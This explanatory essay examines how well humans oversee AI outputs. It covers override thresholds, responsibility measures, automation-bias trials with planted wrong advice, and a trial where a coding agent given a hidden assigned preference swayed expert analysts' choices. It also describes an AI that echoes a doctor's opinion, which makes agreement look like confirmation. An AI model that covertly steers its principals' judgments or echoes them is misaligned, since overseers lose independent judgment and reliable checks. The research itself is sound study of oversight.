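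A doctor reading scans therefore needs a separate criterion for each label. At the first hospital, 870 of the 890 "no bleed" labels are right and 20 are wrong, a ratio of 43.5 to one. Suppose that missing a bleed is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Changing a "no bleed" label risks only a false alarm, so she should change it if her evidence is at least about 2.2 times as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right. Of the 110 "bleed" labels, 80 are right and 30 are wrong. These labels are much more likely to be wrong, but removing a correct one means missing a bleed, so her evidence should be at least about 53 times as likely when the label is wrong. Telling her to "be sceptical of the AI" would be good advice for "no bleed" labels but dangerous for "bleed" labels.

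### Knowledge that changes no decision

At the second hospital, the doctor objects to 150 labels, of which 60 are wrong. Her objection therefore raises the chance that a label is wrong from 10% to 40%, but the label is still more likely to be right. If the hospital learns only that she objects, and both kinds of error are equally harmful, it should keep the label.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove a general version of this point: the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the AI's choice after hearing her opinion. The proof uses the fact that a rational decision-maker cannot expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction. Averaged over everything the doctor might say, keeping the label is worth the same before and after she speaks, so any gain must come from cases in which her opinion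 leads the hospital to switch. However much the doctor knows, consulting her is worth nothing if nothing she could say would change the best choice.

This is almost the situation of the doctor whose d′ is 0.5. Her suspicions carry information, but they are rarely strong enough to outweigh the system's record. The doctor with a d′ of 1.54 is better off because some of her suspicions are much stronger than others. If she overrides only the 38 labels that look worst to her, about two thirds of those labels are wrong.

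Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using an image classifier and five radiologists who looked for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. On average, the radiologists' readings improved the classifier's predictions considerably. When false alarms and missed findings were weighted equally, readings that added more information also tended to be more valuable for the decision in all 25 combinations. When a false alarm was weighted five times as heavily as a missed finding, the same readings had no estimated value for the decision in 18 of the 25. In simulations, Shah and colleagues found that these estimates of value can be badly wrong if the estimated probabilities are systematically too high or too low.

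An objection too weak to justify an override may still justify a second opinion. Suppose the doctor passes the 150 scans to a colleague, who decides them afresh. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes a proof that handing cases to a reviewer raises accuracy exactly when the reviewer is right more often than the AI on those cases. The AI is right on only 90 of these 150 scans, so a colleague who gets more than 60% of them right will reduce the number of errors, even though the AI is right on 90% of scans overall.

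Under a rule in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), review is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of an error by more than the cost of the review divided by the cost of an error. If the colleague would still get 10% of the scans wrong, his review of a label with a 40% chance of being wrong lowers that chance by 30 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than 30% of what a wrong label costs. The 850 labels that the doctor did not question each have about a 5% chance of being wrong. Sending those to the same colleague would add errors, so it would not be worthwhile even if his time were free.

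### Agreement as evidence

So far, the doctor has been judging a label. She might instead read the scan first and then ask the AI for its reading. If they agree, that is evidence that both are right. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the AI formed its answer independently of hers.

Suppose she is right on 70% of scans, the AI is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 scans, both are right on 630 and both are wrong on 30. They agree on 660, and their shared answer is right on about 95% of those. Now suppose the AI echoes her opinion on half of the scans, chosen at random, and answers independently on the rest.

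| Out of 1,000 scans | Independent AI | AI echoes her on half | AI always echoes her |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 660 | 830 | 1,000 |
| Shared answer is right | 630 (95%) | 665 (80%) | 700 (70%) |
| Shared answer is wrong | 30 | 165 | 300 |
| AI disagrees when she is wrong | 270 of 300 (90%) | 135 of 300 (45%) | 0 of 300 |

An AI that always repeats her answer gives her no new information, so her chance of being right stays at the 70% she started with. The AI in the middle column may be more dangerous in practice, because it still disagrees with her often enough to seem independent. If she assumes it is independent, she will expect about 38 of the 830 answers they agree on to be wrong, when 165 are.

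She cannot discover the problem by checking the scans on which she and the AI disagree, either. The AI is right on about 79% of those scans whether it never echoes her or echoes her on half of all scans, and she cannot see the disagreements that echoing removes. Researchers have also applied this kind of Bayesian reasoning to people who talk with agreeable chatbots.

Agreement can mislead even when the AI never echoes anyone, because some scans are hard for everybody. Suppose the AI is still right on 90% of 1,000 scans, but on only 75% of the 300 that the doctor gets wrong. Both are then right on 675 scans and wrong on 75, so a shared answer is right 90% of the time, no more often than the AI's answers overall. A colleague with the same training or a second AI system built from the same data may offer the doctor less confirmation than it appears to.

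When the two disagree, she might decide by comparing how confident each of them is. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining their stated probabilities will in some settings do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same one. A rule that does so may still make an exception when the other party is completely certain. The proof assumes that both are well calibrated, which means that answers given with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

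Suppose, for example, that the doctor is 95% sure of her answer on each of 200 scans. She is right on 190 and wrong on ten, so her confidence is justified overall. The AI disagrees with her on 14 of these scans, the ten she got wrong and four she got right. She is therefore right on only four of the 14 scans where she would have to overrule the AI.

The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't mean that combining judgments usually fails. Peng and colleagues show that it succeeds if the two parties make their errors independently, or if someone has records of how both performed on the same cases and can learn which of them to trust on which kind of case. A hospital can't guarantee independence, but it can collect the records. Without them, the safe policy is for one party to make the decisions and the other to override only obvious mistakes.

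### Measuring how much the human contributes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, approach the value of an overseer from another direction and ask how much of the final decision comes from her. Their measure uses entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability in information theory, which is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for the toss of a fair coin. They divide the entropy of the final action once the AI's output is known by the entropy of the final action overall:

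human share = entropy(action, given the AI's output) ÷ entropy(action)

The doctor's share is 0 if she always accepts the label, because anyone who knows the label then knows the outcome. Her share is 1 if she ignores the labels and they don't help an observer predict what she will do. Douer and Meyer call this share her causal responsibility and distinguish it from the duties of her role.

They calculated what the share should be for a perfectly rational person supervising a weapon that identifies targets, assuming the person and the machine observe different things and value the outcomes alike. The share falls as the machine's d′ rises and increases with the person's. In their main example, it drops below 20% once the machine's d′ is more than double the person's and is close to zero once it is more than triple, even though the person still has the final say on every shot. They conclude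 that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading.

Differences in values can raise the human's share again. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) consider a factory inspector with a d′ of 1, whose aid has a d′ of 2.3. If the inspector and the aid's designers weigh mistakes alike, the inspector's best share is 12%. If the designers instead set the aid to flag nearly every defective item, it also flags 65% of the good ones. A flag is then much weaker evidence of a defect, and the inspector's best share rises to 73%.

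They also tested the model on 60 students, who had to classify rectangles as long or short with the help of a red or green light. In three of the four combinations of student and aid, the students' share was fairly close to the best one. The exception was students with a d′ of 1 and an aid with a d′ of 2.3, who took a share of 46% instead of 12%. With the aid they reached a d′ of 2.0, less than the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better to obey the light. They gave too much weight to their own poor evidence, which is the opposite of the error Skitka's students made when they followed an aid against perfect evidence.

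A large human share therefore does not prove that oversight is good. Suppose the doctor at the first hospital changes 15 of the 110 "bleed" labels and 34 of the 890 "no bleed" labels. Her share is about one half, and it would be the same if she had picked those 15 and 34 labels at random. The share measures how much influence she has, and the hospital needs H and F to find out whether that influence does any good.

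A finding that an operator had only a small share of responsibility is clearly useful for questioning blame. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied a dairy in Israel where sensors alert an operator when a milk tank is empty and ready for cleaning. About once a month a sensor fails, and an operator who obeys the false alert pumps detergent into a tank that still contains milk. The alerts are right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell with 90% accuracy on their own whether a tank was empty, mostly by remembering when they last filled it.

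That sensitivity, a d′ of about 2.6, is respectable but far too low to justify overriding the alert. Even when the operator believes the tank is full, the alert is right 99.8% of the time. Going to look costs the dairy about 750 shekels in lost production if the tank is empty, and flushing a full tank costs about 5,040. With those costs, overriding would be worthwhile only if his hit rate were roughly 600 times his rate of mistaken overrides, and it is nine times. He does best by always obeying the alert, so his share is zero.

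Douer and colleagues then described a costly false alert to five people at the dairy. The operator thought the worker in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the other three broadly agreed with the supervisor. Five people are too few to support a general conclusion.

### What the models leave out

The dairy example also shows that an override can make sense in some cases even though the average operator should never attempt one. A full tank lasts about four hours, and the shift supervisor had filled this one half an hour before the alert, so anyone who knew that could have been almost certain the alert was false. The 90% figure is an average over such cases and others in which the operator has only a vague memory. A screen showing when each tank was last filled might have made an override worthwhile.

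The calculations also treat cases as independent, but in a real department other patients wait while a doctor spends ten minutes on one scan. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in its model, which raises the level of risk at which checking an output is worth the time. A sensible reviewer will therefore let through more of the doubtful outputs when the department is busier. Fatigue also links cases, since a doctor's d′ may change during a shift.

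Weighting one missed bleed the same as 20 false alarms was an assumption, and a patient, a doctor and a hospital's insurer might each choose a different number. A doctor whose criterion looks wrong to the hospital may be weighing the two errors differently.

Finally, the calculations assume that error rates are fixed and known, but overseers are often mistaken about them. Skitka's students believed their aid's directives were 82% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. Anyone who shared that belief would think H had to be only about five times F, when it would have to be nearly 16 times F. Experiments can measure H and F, but the AI's own error rate may change after the experiment ends.

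Such a change is especially dangerous for an overseer who has adapted well to a good system. Suppose the doctor with a d′ of 1.54 has set the best criterion for an AI that is wrong on 2% of scans. A software update then raises the AI's error rate to 20%, and nobody tells her. If she keeps the same criterion, she will catch about eight of the 200 wrong labels in the next 1,000 scans. To do better, she must learn that the system has got worse, perhaps from the engineers who monitor its overall statistics.

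## Experiments in which people receive wrong advice

A hospital can rarely work out a doctor's hit rate from its ordinary records, because nobody may ever learn which labels were wrong. Researchers therefore collect cases with known answers, attach deliberately wrong advice to some of them, and count how often people still answer correctly.

The meaning of that count depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a doctor reads 70% of a set of scans correctly on her own, 90% with correct AI labels and 50% with wrong ones. The gap between correct and wrong labels is 40 points, of which 20 are the benefit of correct labels and 20 are the harm of wrong ones, both measured against her working alone. A trial in which nobody works alone cannot separate the benefit from the harm.

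### Wrong advice compared with right advice and with none

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of AI training that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as their usual references. Half of the physicians saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

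Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the second group was right in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

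Participants could choose whether to look at the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was therefore probably larger than the average effect.

Twenty hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because all the participants had received it. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may come from missing the help of correct advice rather than from being misled.

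An older and larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), did include cases without AI. In it, 457 hospital clinicians in the United States judged the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, and predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points, which accounts for most of the difference in accuracy between the two.

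Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. This made little difference, even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the images clearly showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features such as low bone density.

### Noticing that a system has got worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied a situation close to that of the doctor whose AI deteriorates after a software update. They had 48 people classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. They describe all 48 as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Participants read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its labels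 so that 90% were correct for the first ten sounds, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that and none for the last ten. As a further clue, the pictures of sound waves on the screen did not match the last ten sounds.

Participants were right on 81% of the first ten sounds, when accepting every label would have given them 90%. On the last ten they were right 58% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Every label was wrong by then, so this figure is also their hit rate. They could have scored 100% by reversing every label, but this would have been hard to work out because they were not told which answers were right.

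Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

The experiment also tested cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Half of the participants had to classify each sound and rate their confidence before they saw the label, and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to override more of the wrong labels. It did no better overall and did worse on the last ten sounds, with 52% right compared with 65% in the group that saw the label first.

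The answers that the cognitive forcing group gave before seeing the AI's labels stayed about equally accurate throughout, so fatigue is not a likely explanation. From the second set of ten onwards, these first answers were more accurate than the group's final answers, because participants too often abandoned a correct answer when the AI disagreed. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned themselves when they should have questioned the system, since their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI.

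The trial had 24 people in each group and ten sounds in each set, which is too few to establish that answering first does harm. All participants also heard the four sets in the same order, and few real systems deteriorate to complete failure within 40 cases.

Feedback might have helped them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians feedback in two online experiments with 223 participants in total. Each physician imagined treating 60 patients with a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether that patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, because both kinds of patient responded the same way.

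In the first experiment, the drug raised patients' chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. In the second, it had no effect, and patients had a 70% chance of recovering with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each kind of patient on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Patients labeled highly sensitive | Patients labeled as having low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
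| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: average rating of effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating of effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the drug that worked, the difference in treatment led to about five fewer recoveries out of 30 among patients labeled "low". The physicians rated the drug's effect about correctly for these patients and too highly for the others.

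Overseers who follow a label partly determine what evidence they will see. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had little evidence that such patients recover anyway. But this cannot fully explain the drug's rating. The average physician treated 11 of the "low" patients and left 19 untreated, enough for a rough comparison, and still gave the useless drug a rating of 47.

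Because the AI classified every patient, the experiments cannot show how highly physicians would have rated the useless drug without any AI. People often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway. The AI's classification can explain only the difference of about 20 points between the two ratings.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the classification may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and doctors learn to rely on established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This reasoning justifies the early treatment decisions better than the final ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 outcomes. In ordinary practice, though, they could have consulted medical histories and colleagues, which the experiments did not allow.

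### Errors that nobody planted

Experimenters who write the wrong advice also decide how convincing it is. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, avoided this problem by using the real mistakes of a working AI model. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with the model's estimates. Those estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and often far off for the rest.

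Without a time limit, the AI reduced participants' average error from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7. Their final estimates gave slightly more weight to their own earlier figure than to the AI's, and they moved towards the AI's figure less when it was worse than their own. They could therefore detect its errors to some extent.

The AI made the estimates better on average, but the decisions that participants changed to agree with it became slightly less accurate overall. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumor cells to be reliable, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often participants put an image on the correct side of that line. In 67 of 560 decisions, participants moved from the opposite side of the line to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 were from right to wrong.

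Those 38 decisions are 7% of the total, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. They note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates between 6% and 11%. The rate is a share of all decisions, not the share of AI errors that people accept. Because the total includes many decisions in which the AI was right or the participant was wrong to begin with, the risk when an expert is right and the AI is wrong must be higher than 7%.

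Some of the 38 reversals might also have happened without the AI. A pathologist who estimates 27% one day could easily estimate 23% for the same image two weeks later. Nobody in this experiment made both estimates without the AI, so there is no way to subtract this ordinary variation from the harmful or helpful changes.

### Experience, time pressure and confidence

Experience usually offers some protection against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

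| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a department that looked only at routine performance could hardly have told them apart. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but they still misread more than half of those mammograms.

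Less experienced people also have more to gain from good advice. In *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma*, 45 eye doctors graded 120 photographs of the retina, first alone and later with an AI that the researchers had set to be wrong 30% of the time. Trainees improved by 14 points and experts by nine. When the AI was wrong, the doctors as a group were still right 47.9% of the time, about the same as their 48.4% across all the photographs when working alone. Seeing the photographs a second time may have helped them, but they gained from a quite unreliable system with no obvious loss where it failed.

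Rosbach and colleagues found the same tendency in pathology. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate completely), reliance fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four levels of experience. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, the odds of showing automation bias were less than a tenth as high for more advanced trainees as for junior ones, although with 20 trainees the size of that effect is very uncertain. Experience does not always protect people, since Skitka and Mosier's pilots did no better than undergraduates.

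Experienced people in the same profession can still differ in how readily they follow wrong advice, but short experiments are a poor way to identify those most at risk. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians, and gave each of them wrong advice on two of the eight. They called physicians "susceptible" if they misdiagnosed both of those cases, as 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians did. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other physicians diagnosed both correctly.

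Some doctors may well be more prone to follow wrong advice than others, but most of the spread in these figures could be luck, because each doctor received wrong advice on only two cases. Radiologists were wrong on about half of those cases. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of error on each case, 25% would have been wrong on both and 25% on neither, which is close to what happened. The same calculation for the other physicians predicts 39% and 14%.

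The evidence on time pressure is less consistent. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, participants had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. They gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 19 times in each half. However, the final estimates in these cases were 27.8 points from the truth under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, and average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Nineteen cases are not many, and time pressure also made people less accurate when they worked without the AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. They also point out that a countdown is unlike the pressure of a long list of cases, which a pathologist can manage by spending less time on the easy ones.

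Overseers do not always feel unsure when wrong advice misleads them. The physicians in *Do as AI say* were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. But in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners who received wrong advice about skin lesions, supposedly from an AI, became almost six points more confident, while their rate of correct diagnoses dropped by 24 points. In the heart-sound trial, participants lost confidence in their first answers, although these were as accurate as before. A doctor's confidence may depend as much on whether the AI's advice matches her judgment as on whether she is right. If so, a doctor who flagged only the cases she felt unsure about would miss many important errors.

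### Whether the AI label matters

Automation bias concerns advice from machines, but people also follow wrong advice from other people. *Do as AI say* tested whether the supposed source matters by giving physicians advice written by human experts and telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice reduced accuracy about equally under both labels. The radiologists in the study rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but it misled them just as often. People's reported trust in AI can therefore be a poor guide to how they use its advice.

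Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) reached a similar result for government decisions in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, however, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person it concerned, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this problem selective adherence.

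Selective adherence would be particularly damaging to oversight, because an overseer's chance of catching an error would depend on whom the error affects. Overseers would accept wrong outputs that confirmed their prejudices and might reject correct ones that contradicted them. However, the experiment with civil servants did not reproduce the effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to handle childcare benefits, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials unusually alert to discrimination.

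*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did find that it matters whether a score is labelled as coming from an AI or a person. Teachers in Greece received a piece of student work with a score that was deliberately too harsh or too lenient, which they could revise. Some read that an AI had given the score and others that a person had. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers took part and describes one example in which the score was five, although the marks on the page added up to eight.

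The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that after teachers revised scores that were too harsh, the remaining unfairness was 22% larger when the scores were labeled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. For example, if teachers left a colleague's score one point below the fair mark, they would leave an AI's about 1.2 points below it. The physicians' experiment, which gave each person two pieces of wrong advice, could have missed a moderate effect like this one.

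The choice of remedy depends on whether overseers defer to AI in particular or to advice from any source, although the distinction makes no difference to the student or patient affected. If people defer to any advice they receive before they have thought for themselves, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI addresses only part of the problem.

### Rejecting advice that was right

Planting errors in an AI's advice draws attention to over-reliance, but in several experiments people did worse than the AI because they rejected too much of its correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors used an AI to help diagnose changes in the lining of the oesophagus. In 16% of all cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis.

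According to the published counts, the AI was right in about 85% of cases, and the examiners, with its help, were right in about 74%. They reached the right diagnosis in about 36% of the cases that the AI got wrong, and a wrong diagnosis in about 19% of the cases that it got right. Their hit rate was about twice their rate of mistaken overrides, but by the break-even rule it had to be nearly six times as high for their judgment to improve on the AI's accuracy. Accepting every suggestion would have reduced their share of wrong diagnoses from about 26% to about 15%.

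People can also fail to benefit from an AI without openly overriding it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Some physicians may have rejected the model's better answer, while others may never have seen it because they asked about a detail instead of giving the model the whole case.

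*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, tended to show gains. Combining the two usually helped when people alone were more accurate than the AI and hurt when the AI was more accurate.

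The break-even rule predicts something like this, because it becomes stricter as the AI improves. The first ten heart sounds fit the pattern, since participants were right on 81% of them and the AI was right on 90%. AI systems are now far more capable than those in the meta-analysis, so they are probably more accurate than people on many more tasks. On those tasks, the average overseer would be more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it.

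Oversight can prevent some errors even when it lowers accuracy on average. Participants did better than the AI on the heart sounds with labels that were 60%, 50% and 0% correct. A hospital might accept slightly lower accuracy in normal operation in exchange for some protection against a breakdown. Whether that tradeoff is reasonable depends on how often breakdowns happen and how much of the damage doctors prevent.

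### What planted errors measure

The experimenters' choice of error rate affects the results in two ways that are easy to confuse.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | What the researchers compared wrong advice with |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases for the group with errors | Right advice |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 AI-assisted cases came from a biased model | No advice, and advice from an ordinary model |
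| Gaube and colleagues (2021) | 2 of 8 cases | Right advice |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 cases | Right advice |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 1, 4, 5 and 10 of every ten cases | More reliable advice, and unaided answers from half of the participants |
| Rosbach and colleagues | No planted errors, but substantial mistakes on about half of the images | The same people's earlier unaided estimates |

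First, a high error rate in an experiment exaggerates the total harm. A hospital would not knowingly buy a system that gave wrong advice on half of its patients. Jabbour and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points, and the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If one case in ten resembled those with the biased model, clinicians would still gain about 1.5 points on average from the AI. The gain would disappear at about one case in five. This assumes that changing the mix of cases would not change how clinicians respond to each kind.

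People could catch wrong advice more often in these experiments than they would with real systems, even though the experiments overestimate the overall damage. Someone who gets three wrong recommendations in six cases has a fair chance of becoming suspicious, while a doctor who gets one in a thousand after months of good service has much less reason to look for errors. The doctor also has patients to see, whereas participants in a trial may guess that the researchers have hidden errors for them to find.

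The experimenters also choose which errors to plant. In *Do as AI say*, wrong advice was especially harmful on X-rays with an abnormality behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss things anyway. Doctors would look much worse at catching wrong advice in a trial full of such cases than in one full of absurd errors. This is a good reason to use errors from a working system, as Rosbach and colleagues did, although they could not choose which mistakes the model made.

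Even a trial with realistic errors may leave the cause of failure unclear. Suppose two doctors each override 25 of 100 planted errors, but the first also changes 1.4% of the right labels and the second changes 12%. The first doctor has a d′ of about 1.5 and a high criterion, so she can tell wrong labels from right ones fairly well but is reluctant to object. The second has a d′ of only 0.5 and often objects to right labels. A trial that counts only planted errors gives them the same score. If the hospital then encouraged both to object more, the first would catch many more errors while wrongly changing a moderate number of right labels, and the second would mostly change right labels to wrong ones.

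To tell them apart, researchers must also report what people do with right advice, preferably on cases of similar difficulty. It also helps to ask participants for an answer before showing them the advice. In the heart-sound trial, this step did not improve participants' final decisions, but it showed that they lost accuracy after they saw the label. Their first answers had not become less accurate, so they had not stopped listening to the recordings, which points to deference more than to inattention. Nobody knows what the group that saw the label first would have answered alone, and the same is true of the participants in most of these experiments.

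## Experiments with AI agents on questions of judgment

Trials with planted errors need questions with known answers, which much professional work lacks. Suppose a hospital asks an analyst whether its scan reader is worth keeping. She could count the bleeds that doctors still miss or the hours they save, which might lead to opposite recommendations. She gives the job to an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, and it counts the hours. However carefully she checks its work, she won't find an error, because it hasn't made one. Her only cue to step in is that she would have counted the bleeds, which she will notice only if she has her own view of what to measure.

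An expert who lets an AI agent run without approving each step may never see a choice between several reasonable answers, even though that choice is supposed to reflect her experience and values. Experienced users let the agent run this way in over 40% of the sessions in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that people usually assume experts who delegate work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

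Hit rates and mistaken overrides don't apply to questions of judgment, because both depend on knowing which outputs are wrong. Researchers can instead change what the agent prefers and see whether people's choices change with it.

### The farm cooperative trial

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, studied 50 analysts trained in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. The analysts advised a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. A productivity gain of about 3% to 4% would justify extending it, but the board had not defined productivity.

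Each analyst therefore had to make four analytical choices before recommending anything. Any one of these choices could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it to the other side of the board's threshold.

The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. For each choice, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this preference the agent's lean. The agent had hidden instructions to make the strongest honest case for its lean. It was not allowed to invent data or hide results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way. The analysts did not know the leans had been assigned, and according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), none suspected it.

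The results for each choice come from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press account of the trial.

| Choice | The two options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more | 90% |
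| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time on enrolled and other farms, or compare their levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

Analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have agreed with it about half the time by chance. About 86% chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when it favoured the alternative, so the agent's lean moved choices by 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

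In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one. Herdagdelen and colleagues think many analysts did not yet have an opinion. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives.

Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts only limited protection against being swayed by the agent. In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before hearing the agent's. Analysts changed sides in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% where it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in a one-line reply.

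The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain effect. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured ending it. The registered estimate was a difference of 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. With so few analysts, the true effect could be zero or about twice the estimate.

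This doesn't mean the analysts kept control of the recommendation. By the time they reached it, their estimate was already above or below the board's threshold, which left little to decide. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An overseer who reviews only the last step of an agent's work may therefore find that the earlier steps have already settled it.

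### How far the result reaches

The agent in this trial argued for an assigned option. Analysts might follow an ordinary agent less often, since it may mention its preference only in passing or list both options. But ordinary agents also have preferences. When Herdagdelen and colleagues ran the agent repeatedly without assigning it a preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

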